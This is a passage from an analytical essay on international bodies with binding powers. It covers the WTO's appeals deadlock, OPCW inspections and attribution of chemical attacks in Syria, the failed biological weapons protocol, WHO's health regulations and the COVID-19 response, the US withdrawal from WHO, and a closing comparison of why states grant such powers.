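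Borlini (2026), in *What the Failed WTO Meeting in Yaoundé Revealed About its Future*, is less gloomy, noting that 66 members, which account for about 70 percent of world trade, went ahead with their own agreement on digital commerce. But he warns that if members do too much in smaller groups, the WTO may stop serving its members as a whole.

EFE's *La OMC crea un panel para dirimir la disputa UE-Rusia* and McLoone (2026) reported that on 25 September 2026 the United States blocked the start of the selection of Appellate Body judges for the hundredth time. It did so for the 102nd time on 24 November. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), American diplomats said they had identified 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019, and that the Appellate Body could not operate while members were still discussing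 reform. Colombia replied that discussing reform does not release members from their duty to fill the vacancies.

Some members are now considering making panel reports final, with no appeals, and discussed the idea at an information session on 27 October. This would stop losing parties from blocking rulings by appealing to a body that cannot hear appeals. It would also remove the safeguard that governments demanded in 1994 in return for giving up their veto. Any member could block the change.

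## Chemical weapons: the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has 193 member states, and its inspectors visit private chemical plants as well as military sites. Its members are willing to outvote one another. In 2018 they voted, over Russia's objections, to let OPCW staff identify who had carried out chemical attacks. At the World Trade Organization, by contrast, one government has kept the appeals court closed because the other members will not outvote it.

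### How inspectors got into private plants

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but not their production or storage, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind. The United States and the Soviet Union built large arsenals during the Cold War, and Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria acquired their own, according to the US National Defense University.

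Talks on a complete ban made little progress for years, mainly because the Soviet Union would not admit foreign inspectors. In 1984 the United States proposed inspecting any suspect site at short notice. The Soviet Union, by then under Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted this in 1987, and American officials had to consider that foreigners might inspect their own secret sites. By 1991 the United States was asking for more protection for such sites. Iraq's gas attacks on Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s gave governments another reason to complete the treaty. They signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it took effect in April 1997.

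The treaty had to cover private industry because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both pen ink and mustard gas. Chemical companies worried about their trade secrets, but they had also suffered from revelations that Western firms had supplied Iraq and Libya. Industry representatives advised the negotiators, and some companies opened their plants for trial inspections. In Britain the treaty took effect only after "intensive consultations" with the industry, according to the energy department, DESNZ, which now oversees the treaty there.

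Trade limits gave companies another reason to want their governments to join the treaty. As Tucker explains in *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban*, members may not export the most sensitive chemicals to states outside it, and need an end-use certificate before exporting some others. When the US Senate hesitated in 1997, the main American industry association warned that staying out could cost its companies up to $600 million a year in sales. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect. Trade limits have been less persuasive to governments with military reasons for staying out, such as those of Egypt, Israel and North Korea.

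### Routine inspections

The treaty defines chemical weapons by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as one unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds it in suitable types and amounts. This definition covers poisons nobody has invented yet. But inspectors cannot watch every chemical, so routine inspections rely on lists called schedules.

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Warfare agents and ingredients with almost no commercial use, such as sarin |
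| Schedule 2 | Chemicals with small-scale commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, an ingredient of plastics |
| Other plants | Makers of more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

Governments declare the plants that handle more than set quantities of chemicals, and inspectors check the declarations by touring the buildings, reading records and sometimes taking samples. Schedule 1 plants get the closest scrutiny. For the last category, software selects a small fraction of sites each year. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) compares the method to risk assessment and spot checks, and contrasts it with the strict accounts that nuclear inspectors keep.

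A cheat might also look for equipment in the last category. Tucker reports that by late 2006 members had declared 5,225 such plants, and that 10 to 15 percent had flexible equipment that could make warfare agents or their ingredients. Yet in 2005 inspectors spent 15,519 working days watching members destroy old weapons and only 2,651 at industrial plants. Some developing countries opposed moving inspectors to the unlisted plants because they would then receive more of the inspections. In July 2023 members finished destroying the stockpiles they had declared by then.

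Protecting trade secrets creates another gap. Inspectors' instruments can identify most compounds in a sample, but at commercial plants their software normally reports only matches with the OPCW's database of listed chemicals and their breakdown products. A government planning to cheat would therefore choose an unlisted poison. The Soviet Union had developed such poisons, the Novichok nerve agents, which members added to the schedules only after an attacker used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018.

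### An inspection of any site, on demand

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for challenge inspections to deal with secret plants. Any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused government has no right to refuse.

The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. At least 31 members, three-quarters of the full Council, must vote to stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request. Asada (2006) points out in *The Challenge Inspection System of the Chemical Weapons Convention* that absences and abstentions therefore favour an inspection. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both sit on the Council, 39 members remain, and any nine of them can let the inspection proceed by not voting to stop it.

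The inspected government still gets some time. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* requires at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. The government then has up to 36 hours to bring the inspectors to the site, and the two sides can argue for another 72 over its boundary:

12 + 36 + 72 = 120 hours

The government may propose a different boundary, but the new one must enclose the whole area that the accuser named. The government must also record vehicles leaving the site until the inspectors arrive and take over. Asada considers that record worthless if the government means to hide evidence. But inspectors can sample air, soil and waste water just outside the boundary while they wait. Asada also cites experts who think five days is too short to remove every trace of a warfare agent from the vessels that made it, so the inspection depends largely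 on whether inspectors can reach those vessels.

### Managed access

Managed access lets the host government limit what inspectors see inside the boundary. The government may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or restrict laboratory tests to the presence or absence of listed chemicals. At a drug factory, inspectors could test a swab from a covered reactor and learn whether the reactor had held sarin, without learning the recipe for the drug.

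The government must then make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that what it has hidden is unrelated to the accusation. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It cannot cite national security to conceal a violation. The inspectors assess in their report how far the government cooperated, so excessive secrecy counts against it.

These protections can reduce the chance of finding anything. A government may ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings instead of entering all of them. If one of a site's twenty buildings hides a laboratory and inspectors may enter five, they have a one-in-four chance of choosing it. Tests limited to listed chemicals would also miss a new poison. Trapp, who worked for the OPCW for 13 years, told Tucker that in such a case inspectors could insist on full analysis and report a refusal.

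### Why nobody has demanded one

No government has ever requested a challenge inspection. In the treaty's first decade, the United States publicly accused China, Iran, Russia and Sudan of violations without requesting one. Tucker lists several deterrents to making a request, and *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) weighs them in the case of Syria, the most obvious candidate for an inspection. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta led Western governments to threaten air strikes. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but new attacks followed.

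An accuser must supply the information behind its suspicion, which could expose secret sources. That may explain American caution over Iran, but it is a poor explanation for Syria, where victims had posted thousands of videos. On 14 April 2018, a week after a chlorine attack killed about 43 people in Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at three Syrian sites, including 76 at a research centre in Barzah. After that, they had little reason to worry about revealing that they suspected the centre.

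Barzah better illustrates the risk of finding nothing. OPCW inspectors had already visited it under a special Council decision, and in November 2017 they saw no sign of a violation. Syria had delayed their first visit, earlier that year, until more than five weeks after receiving notice. A challenge inspection would have left Syria far less time to hide evidence, but a second clean report would have helped President Bashar al-Assad claim innocence.

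Accusers also fear that the other side will demand an inspection in return. Greengarden is too optimistic in expecting the Council to block a spiteful request from Syria, because the rules make spiteful requests as hard to block as genuine ones. Syria's request would have gone ahead if just eleven Council members had declined to block it. A joint request by several governments would at least spread the risk of retaliation among them.

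Some governments, including China, Iran and Russia, have argued that an accuser must exhaust all consultations before requesting an inspection. The European Union disagrees, and the treaty's text favours its position. Article IX encourages consultation "without prejudice" to the right to request an inspection, and the drafters weakened the wording on consultation from "shall" to "should".

Events in Syria suggest that the main obstacle is political. In September 2013 the Council told inspectors to visit any site that a member linked to Syria's weapons programme, unless the director-general thought the visit unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. The Council could not vote to stop such a visit, yet nobody asked for one. Trapp thinks governments feared the political consequences and the damage a failed inspection would do to the procedure. The director-general instead set up missions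 that worked with Syria's consent. They collected useful evidence, but they had no terms of reference negotiated by all members, so Syria and Russia found it easier to attack their methods.

### The vote of June 2018

In 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint inquiry with the OPCW to identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. After the inquiry blamed Syrian forces, Russia vetoed its renewal, and its mandate ended in late 2017. The OPCW's own fact-finding mission could establish whether an attack had occurred, but not who was responsible.

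After the Salisbury attack, Britain led a campaign for a special session of the OPCW's full membership. The members try for consensus and, if that fails, can decide by two-thirds of those present and voting. On 27 June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The decision needed only 71 of the 106 votes cast. Because many states abstained or stayed away, the 82 supporters made up only 42 percent of the membership. The decision also lets the director-general help a member identify the attackers in a case of its own, if the member asks.

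Russia and its allies said this was a disguised amendment. An amendment fails if a single member votes against it, so Russia could have blocked one alone. They also argued that assigning blame is the Security Council's job.

Supporters relied on the treaty's text, under which the full membership must review compliance and act to promote the treaty's purpose. The treaty already provides for inspectors investigating an attack to report evidence of where the weapon came from. Naming an attacker goes further than tracing a weapon, so the objection has some basis. But the 2018 decision imposes no punishment. Trapp describes the investigators as gathering facts and leaving judgement and any response to the member governments, and the Security Council keeps all its powers. Russia and China tried to reopen the issue that November and lost by 82 votes to 30. Members then voted 99 to 27 for a budget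 that funded the new team.

### What the investigators found

The team issued five reports by January 2026, covering seven attacks.

| Report | Attack | Chemical | Held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Ltamenah, three attacks in March 2017 | Sarin and chlorine | Syrian air force |
| 2021 | Saraqib, February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| 2023 | Douma, April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
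| 2024 | Marea, September 2015 | Mustard gas | Islamic State |
| 2026 | Kafr Zeita, October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |

The standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a criminal court's. In the latest case, the team concluded that a helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder that injured 35 named people, according to The Brussels Times' *OPCW implicates Syrian air force as EU condemns chemical weapon attacks* (2026). In April 2021, after the first two reports, members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote and to sit on the Council. Assad's government denied the allegations and stayed in power until rebels overthrew it in December 2024.

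Inspectors gained access because Syria's government changed, and no OPCW vote had brought about that change. In May 2026 they found undeclared bombs and rockets, some resembling the weapons used at Ghouta and Ltamenah, cash.ch's *Zahlreiche Chemiewaffenbestände in Syrien entdeckt* reported. These weapons strongly support the earlier findings because they are physical evidence that Assad's government had kept from the OPCW. In August inspectors confirmed the destruction of 42 bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). The bombs were unfilled, and 19 of 26 questions about Syria's original declaration remain open, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. At the members' annual conference in November, Syria's delegation said it had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, Asharq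 Al-Awsat reported.

### The removal of José Bustani

The OPCW's readiness to vote has also reduced its independence somewhat. The treaty forbids its staff to take instructions from any government. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat and its first director-general, won a second term unanimously in 2000. In late 2001 the United States accused him of poor management, particularly financial management, and called for a replacement, as Mathews (2006) recounts in *The First Review Conference of the CWC*. Bustani said the United States really wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have sent inspectors there while Washington was considering war.

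In April 2002 a special session of OPCW member states removed the Director-General, José Bustani, by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The United States paid more than a fifth of the budget, and members feared it would stop paying. In 2003 the tribunal that hears OPCW staff disputes ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not return to his post.

The ruling gives later directors some legal protection, but it came too late to keep Bustani in office. The OPCW's later work on Syria shows that its staff can withstand hostility from Russia. It is weaker evidence that they could withstand hostility from the United States, which supported that work.

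### Why biological weapons have no inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans a class of weapons but has no inspectorate. In 1995, after the exposure of secret Soviet and Iraqi programmes, its members began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected breaches. They had a draft of about 210 pages by spring 2001. The United States rejected it that July and in December proposed ending the negotiations. The members suspended their review conference for almost a year and never adopted the protocol.

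American officials argued that inspections for biological weapons would miss cheating while exposing trade secrets and defensive research. They were partly right about cheating. A militarily useful stock of chemicals weighs tonnes, and the chemical treaty's negotiators had a one-tonne yardstick in mind. Declared amounts reveal much less about biological weapons, because a laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a single vial, in the same equipment that makes vaccines, and then sterilise the tanks. The objection is weaker against investigations of a suspicious outbreak or a particular site, and European governments thought imperfect checks were better than none.

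Political support was also weaker. American drug companies, unlike the chemical industry, largely opposed routine visits, because a leaked strain or process could be worth more to a competitor than a chemical plant's records. Some developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen Western controls on exports of biological equipment, but Western governments refused. A member that suspects another of making biological weapons can still ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

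## Disease outbreaks: the World Health Organization's regulations

Like biological weapons, natural outbreaks have no international inspectorate. The World Health Organization (WHO), a UN agency, relies on governments to report dangerous diseases and needs their permission to investigate. But it can make rules more easily than most international bodies, because its health regulations bind every member that doesn't opt out.

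### Rules that bind by silence

WHO's constitution took effect in 1948. Article 21 allows the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of all members, to adopt regulations on five subjects. Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), East Germany's official gazette, reprints the list: quarantine and other measures against the spread of disease, names for diseases and causes of death, diagnostic methods, the safety and strength of medicines in international trade, and the advertising and labelling of those medicines. Under Article 22, a regulation comes into force for all members after due notice, except those that reject it or file a reservation in time.

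The World Health Assembly can adopt regulations by a simple majority of the votes cast, whereas a health treaty needs two-thirds of the votes and binds only the states that ratify it. A state can opt out of the regulations, but a late rejection has no effect. This is stricter than in civil aviation, where a state can file a difference whenever its practice departs from a standard.

The World Health Assembly has used its power to adopt regulations on only two of the five subjects it covers, disease names in 1948 and quarantine in 1951. WHO issues recommendations rather than regulations on medicines, where binding rules would constrain national regulators and drug companies.

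### From six diseases to any dangerous event

The 1951 regulations replaced older quarantine treaties and covered six diseases: cholera, plague, relapsing fever, smallpox, typhus and yellow fever. By 1981 only cholera, plague and yellow fever remained on the list. AIDS and Ebola were never on it, and WHO depended on what governments officially reported.

Governments had good reason not to report outbreaks. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, other countries restricted imports of its food and tourists stayed away, costing it hundreds of millions of dollars.

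SARS, a new pneumonia, appeared in southern China in November 2002, but China did not report it to WHO until February 2003. By July it had killed nearly 800 people in about a dozen countries and territories. WHO advised travellers to avoid affected places, although no rule clearly allowed it to. Governments had been discussing a revision of the regulations since 1995, and the outbreak led them to finish it. The International Health Regulations of 2005, in force since 2007, cover any event that could spread disease across borders, whatever its cause. No government rejected them, though India and the United States filed reservations.

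### From a local report to a global emergency

A government must be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours. It considers whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether other countries are likely to restrict travel or trade. If the event meets any two of these four criteria, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. WHO should therefore learn of it within 72 hours of the report reaching the national authorities.

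Since 2005 WHO has also been able to act on unofficial sources, such as news reports and doctors' messages. It must first ask the government concerned to verify the information, and the government has 24 hours to reply and share what it knows. If the government declines WHO's help, WHO can share its information with other states when the risk is large enough.

The Director-General decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern", the WHO's formal alarm. He consults the affected government, but can go ahead without its consent if they do not agree within 48 hours. A committee of outside experts advises him, but the final decision is his alone. The affected government can address the committee but cannot postpone its meeting. In July 2022 Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox although nine of the committee's fifteen members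 were against it.

WHO's Director-General can declare an international health emergency over a government's objection, a power few international officials have. But the recommendations that follow, on matters such as border screening or quarantine, are "non-binding advice" under the regulations and expire after three months unless he renews them. States can impose stricter measures than WHO advises, but must give WHO their reasons if these measures significantly disrupt travel or trade.

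### Wuhan, January 2020

The first weeks of COVID-19 tested each step.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | WHO's China office finds a public notice from Wuhan's health commission about cases of pneumonia |
| 1 January 2020 | WHO asks China for information |
| 3 January | China reports 44 cases |
| 11 January | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
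| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people |
| 22–23 January | WHO's expert committee divides evenly, and Tedros declares no emergency |
| 30 January | The committee meets again and Tedros declares an emergency |

WHO's use of unofficial sources worked, as it learned of the outbreak from a website. Verification was slower, because China took two days to supply information that the regulations call for within one. The Associated Press later obtained recordings of meetings that January in which WHO officials complained that China was withholding data, even as WHO praised China in public. WHO could not compel China to answer, so its officials had reason to flatter the government they depended on. The praise later damaged WHO's credibility.

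In May 2021 an independent panel led by Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, found that the COVID-19 outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January 2020, eight days before Tedros declared one. The panel also called February a lost month, in which many governments waited to see what would happen instead of preparing.

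The US health department said WHO's delay had lost "critical weeks", according to WIBC's *Trump Administration Finalizes U.S. Withdrawal From WHO*. The panel's finding supports a delay of about one week. The department also blamed WHO for declaring a pandemic too late, but the regulations did not provide for such a declaration at the time. Many governments did little after WHO raised the alarm, so an earlier alarm might have changed less than the American criticism implies.

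### Neither inspectors nor judges

WHO can offer to send experts, but they can enter a country only if its government accepts. An international team reached Wuhan in January 2021, more than a year after the first cases, to study the origin of the virus on terms negotiated with China. The team asked for raw data on the earliest patients but did not receive it. In July 2021 China rejected WHO's plan for a second phase of the study, which included audits of laboratories.

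The independent panel proposed giving WHO access to outbreak sites at short notice, a much milder version of the challenge inspections in the chemical weapons treaty. Governments feared for their sovereignty and did not agree. The proposal also carried a risk for WHO, which works through health ministries that might share less information with an inspector than with an adviser.

Article 56 of the regulations sets out a deliberately weak process for settling disputes. Governments that disagree must first negotiate. They can then take the dispute to the Director-General if both sides agree. A state can also accept compulsory arbitration in advance, but this applies only to disputes with states that have done the same. Governments have hardly used any of these steps.

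In November 2021 South African scientists quickly reported a new variant of the coronavirus, later named Omicron, and within days dozens of countries had barred travellers from southern Africa against WHO's advice. South Africa's foreign ministry said the bans amounted to punishing the country for its skill in detecting variants, but the government did not start a case. It could not have forced the other countries into arbitration, and most had lifted their bans before any tribunal could have ruled. The next government to find a new variant has the same reason to hesitate before reporting it that Peru's neighbours had in 1991.

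### The 2024 amendments

In January 2022 the United States, later joined by forty other members, proposed revising the regulations, according to *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024). One American proposal would have required WHO to tell other states what it knew if a government had not accepted its help within 48 hours. Governments submitted more than 300 proposals in all and adopted a much smaller set by consensus on 1 June 2024. The final text omits the 48-hour limit and changes the 2005 wording that WHO "may" share its information to "should".

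The amendments, in force since 19 September 2025, also created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee of all parties to oversee how states apply the regulations. The United States and the European Union had wanted a body with more power to examine compliance. African governments preferred one that would only advise and assist, and their model largely prevailed. Unlike the ozone treaty's committee, the new committee cannot recommend penalties. It began its first meeting on 31 August 2026. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), in *Draft ToR of IHR Implementation Committee Risks Compromising States Parties' Oversight*, object that its draft rules would weaken governments' control over WHO staff.

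Eleven states rejected the amendments by the July 2025 deadline, and New Zealand followed in March 2026. The Otago Daily Times' *Baffling back-out* counted five outright refusals, by Argentina, Israel, Italy, New Zealand and the United States, and seven rejections by states that said they needed more time. Germany's government said it greatly regretted having to reject amendments that its parliament had not yet approved. Canada's cabinet later cleared the way for acceptance, according to Rebel News' *Canada's governor general quietly locks the country*, a hostile account on a partisan site.

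Many of these delays stem from an amendment that the Assembly adopted in 2022, which grew out of the American proposals. It cut the time for rejecting later amendments from 18 months to 10, which is too short for some parliaments. Some governments that wanted the 2024 amendments therefore had to reject them, though they can withdraw the rejection later. Eight other governments, including France and South Africa, accepted the amendments but asked for another year to change their laws.

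Even so, the opt-out largely worked as its drafters intended. The regulations have 197 parties, so twelve rejections leave 185 bound, most of them without ever having to decide to accept.

### The sovereignty objection

Opponents object that these rules take public health decisions away from national governments. HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) claimed that the amendments would give WHO "the ability to order global lockdowns". New Zealand's foreign minister, Winston Peters, said that decisions about New Zealanders' health should be made "from Wellington, not Geneva".

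Tedros replied that WHO cannot impose lockdowns or similar measures (Observador, *Estados Unidos rejeitam alterações adotadas pela OMS para combater pandemias*, 2025). He is right, because the amended regulations still define WHO's recommendations as non-binding and confirm each state's right to make its own health laws. New Zealand itself adopted stricter measures against COVID-19 than WHO advised. South Centre (2025), a research organisation of developing countries, calls the rejections misguided.

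The objection is stronger when it concerns how states become bound. A health minister who does nothing for ten months can commit the country to new legal duties without a vote in parliament. Those duties include building the capacity to respond to misinformation in an emergency, on which Switzerland filed a reservation to protect free speech. But a government that dislikes this can reject the amendments, as twelve did, or require its parliament's approval before letting the deadline pass. The opt-out therefore protects sovereignty reasonably well when a government pays attention, but it protects a legislature less well when the government would rather not consult it.

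### The American exit

On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO, citing the organisation's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and the political influence of its members. The United States considers its withdrawal to have taken effect on 22 January 2026.

Steven Solomon, WHO's principal legal officer, told NPR that the drafters of WHO's constitution deliberately included no right to leave (*The U.S. says its divorce from WHO is final on Jan. 22*, 2026). When the United States joined in 1948, however, Congress reserved the right to withdraw on a year's notice, provided the country paid what it owed. The United States has not paid the $278 million it owes for 2024–25, but its government denies that withdrawal depends on payment. The legal scholar Lawrence Gostin calls leaving without paying unlawful but sees nothing to stop the president from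 doing it. Solomon said it is up to the other members to decide whether the withdrawal counts.

The wording of the 1948 reservation favours WHO, but the dispute has little practical effect, because no one can make a government attend meetings or pay. When the Soviet Union and its allies walked out in 1949–50, WHO listed them as inactive members until they returned years later. Argentina had reserved no right to leave, but it left too, in March 2026, according to Barnett's *New Zealand rejects WHO pandemic reform*, a blog post critical of WHO.

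Leaving WHO does not by itself free a state from the health regulations, which non-members can also join. The State Department believed the 2024 amendments would still bind the United States after its exit, so it rejected them separately.

The loss of American money matters more. The United States had paid about $111 million a year in dues and $570 million in voluntary contributions, according to The Independent's *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization*. 林 (2026) reported in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* that WHO cut its base budget for 2026–27 by 21 percent, to $4.2 billion, and lost 2,371 of the 9,401 staff it had at the start of 2025. China promised an extra $500 million over five years, which per year is roughly a seventh of the American payments, but 17 months later there was no public record of any transfer. The European coal and steel authority avoided this dependence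 on member states' payments by taxing companies directly.

The United States has also lost access to other countries' outbreak data, and American officials acknowledged that they had not settled how to replace it. The US government has signed health agreements with dozens of countries, but a new disease may first appear in one that has not signed.

### The Pandemic Agreement

The Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after a committee vote of 124 to 0 with 11 abstentions. It commits states to prevent outbreaks, strengthen their health systems and share vaccines more fairly. The treaty needs 60 ratifications to take effect. One clause denies WHO's staff "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" national laws or policies, or to impose measures such as lockdowns, vaccine mandates and travel bans. The clause is a pre-emptive response to the objection that the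 agreement would weaken national sovereignty, but it removes no power that WHO had.

No state can sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens. The bargain behind the annex dates from 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories because foreign companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Under the agreement, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20 percent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of that as donations.

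The dispute is over how to hold companies to their side of the deal. Developed countries want researchers to be able to download sequences anonymously. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* sets out the objection that if nobody knows who used a sequence, nobody can require that user to share the resulting vaccine. Developing countries therefore want enforceable contracts. Supporters of open access answer that registration and contracts could slow research when speed matters most. Both concerns are reasonable, but developing countries would give up their main leverage once they shared a sequence, while companies would owe vaccines only later.

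Governments missed their first deadline for agreeing the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), the World Health Assembly of May 2026. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that in September they were still negotiating the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential and the role of sequence databases. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that they reaffirmed a new target of May 2027 after another round in November.

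## When states grant such powers, and when the powers last

The World Health Organization can pass binding rules by a simple majority, but it cannot punish a government that breaks them. The other seven cases combine strong and weak powers differently.

| Body | Power | Founding conditions | Voting rule | Who is regulated | Enforcement | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Sets flight standards, decides disputes | Wartime growth of aviation (1944) | Two-thirds of the Council, with an opt-out | States, and airlines through them | Other states turn aircraft away | Standards in daily use; first ruling on the merits under appeal |
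| Coal and steel community; Euratom | Orders, levies and inspections | French fear of Germany, Allied occupation (1951) | Independent executive; ministers approve the harshest measures | Companies | Fines; outside administrators | Coal and steel treaty expired in 2002; Euratom active |
| IAEA | Inspects nuclear material | Spread of the bomb, demand for reactors (1957, 1970) | Simple majority of the Board | States and their nuclear plants | Report to the Security Council | No access to Iran's bombed sites |
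| Montreal Protocol | Tightens limits on listed chemicals | Ozone loss, few producers (1987) | Two-thirds, binding on all; never used | States, and factories through them | Aid, cautions, loss of trading rights | Working, with less new money |
| ISA | Licenses seabed mining | Hopes of mining, rich states' terms met (1982, 1994) | Four chambers for licences, consensus for rules | Mining contractors | Fines, loss of contract | No mining code; United States preparing its own permits |
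| WTO | Rules on trade disputes | Anger at vetoes and American tariffs (1995) | Reverse consensus for rulings, consensus for judges | States | Authorised retaliation | Appeals court without judges |
| OPCW | Inspects chemical plants, identifies attackers | End of the Cold War, Iraq's gas attacks (1993) | Two-thirds if consensus fails | States and chemical plants | Loss of voting rights | Working; no challenge inspection yet |
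| WHO | Makes health regulations, declares emergencies | Post-war founding (1948), SARS (2005) | Simple majority, with an opt-out | States | None | Regulations in force; United States gone |

Researchers and diplomats offer several explanations for why states grant such powers. Cases where states granted them are not enough to test these explanations, because the same conditions may have been present when governments refused. Five refusals from the same histories help with the comparison: the Baruch Plan of 1946, the Havana trade charter of 1948, the European army that France rejected in 1954, the biological weapons protocol of 2001 and the short-notice outbreak inspections proposed in 2021.

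### A recent shock

Several grants followed a crisis. SARS preceded the health regulations of 2005, the discovery of Iraq's secret enrichment preceded the IAEA's Additional Protocol, and the Salisbury poisoning preceded the OPCW vote of 2018. Other crises, some of them larger, led to less. After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union still did not accept the Baruch Plan. Letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in the autumn of 2001, but that December the United States proposed ending the talks on biological inspections. After COVID-19 killed millions of people, governments still refused to give WHO short-notice access to outbreak sites.

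Governments had often been working on the successful designs before the disaster. They had been revising the health regulations since 1995, for example, and a joint inquiry had identified perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria before the OPCW's members gave its own staff that task. A shock can hurry governments towards a design that most of them already accept, but they still have to agree on who will bear the cost.

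### A leading state that gains

The United States wanted trade rulings that losers could not veto, expected the benefits of cutting ozone-depleting chemicals to exceed the costs, and had proposed short-notice inspections of suspect chemical sites. The International Seabed Authority (ISA) is the clearest exception to this American support, because it opened without the United States as a member. Even so, Germany, Japan, France and Britain joined only after negotiators had rewritten the mining rules to suit industrial countries.

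One powerful state's support is not enough to get a plan adopted. The United States would have gained from the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union expected to lose from it and could block it. In all five refusals, a government or legislature whose consent the plan needed thought it would have to give up too much. This explanation is a little circular, since the refusals are part of the evidence for what they thought. But the same governments sometimes agreed once the terms changed. China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol until the Multilateral Fund offered to pay their factories' extra costs.

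A state's gains from a treaty can also shrink after it joins. The United States asked for stronger trade rulings when other governments were blocking those in its favour. It later turned against the judges as they struck down its own anti-dumping methods, although the treaty had not changed.

### Something to measure, and few producers

Officials could count coal in tonnes and calculate CFC consumption from customs records, and nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium. Ease of measurement helps to explain why there are inspectors for chemical weapons but not for biological weapons. It matters much less for rule-making, since WHO's regulations cover undiscovered diseases and many aviation standards concern training and procedures.

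Good measurement also does not guarantee access. The IAEA had a precise figure for Iran's stock of its most enriched uranium before the 2025 attacks, but can no longer check it.

The ozone negotiations were easier because there were few producers, and the steel industry of the 1950s also had fairly few firms. But aviation has hundreds of airlines and standards that cover almost every country, while ISA has only 21 contractors and still has no mining code. A concentrated industry helps when its main firms can profit from the rule, as DuPont could by selling substitutes for CFCs.

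### The cost of staying out, and ways to opt out

A country outside the aviation system could have its aircraft turned away abroad, and a country outside the Montreal Protocol faced trade bans. These penalties hurt companies, which may press their government to join, as the American chemical industry did in 1997 over the chemical weapons treaty. They work less well on governments with military reasons to stay out, like the few that remain outside that treaty. WHO's regulations spread without any such penalty, helped by a rule that counts a state's silence as acceptance.

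Opt-outs help to explain why the health regulations and the aviation standards reach so many states, because a government that dislikes one rule can refuse it and keep the rest. But opt-outs are not essential to wide reach. No party can opt out of an adjustment to the Montreal Protocol, though developing countries receive money and extra time to comply.

Koremenos (2020), in *The Continent of International Law*, finds that the average agreement lets a member withdraw from the whole treaty but has no escape clause, which would let it suspend an obligation in hard times. The WTO does have escape clauses, but none lets a member refuse a single ruling it considers wrong. The United States used its veto to stop the whole appeals court. A narrower way to object might have limited the damage, although the United States also rejected a compromise that answered several of its complaints.

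### An earlier, weaker body

GATT preceded the WTO, and a convention that required no cuts preceded the Montreal Protocol. In both cases, officials learned to work together and found out where the weaker system failed. But the coal and steel authority and ISA received most of their powers at the start, and the Biological Weapons Convention has had no inspectors for half a century. In aviation, the stronger body came first. Under a 1919 treaty, an air commission could change technical rules for all its members by a three-quarters vote. The delegates in Chicago gave ICAO a wider membership and let each state opt out of technical rules.

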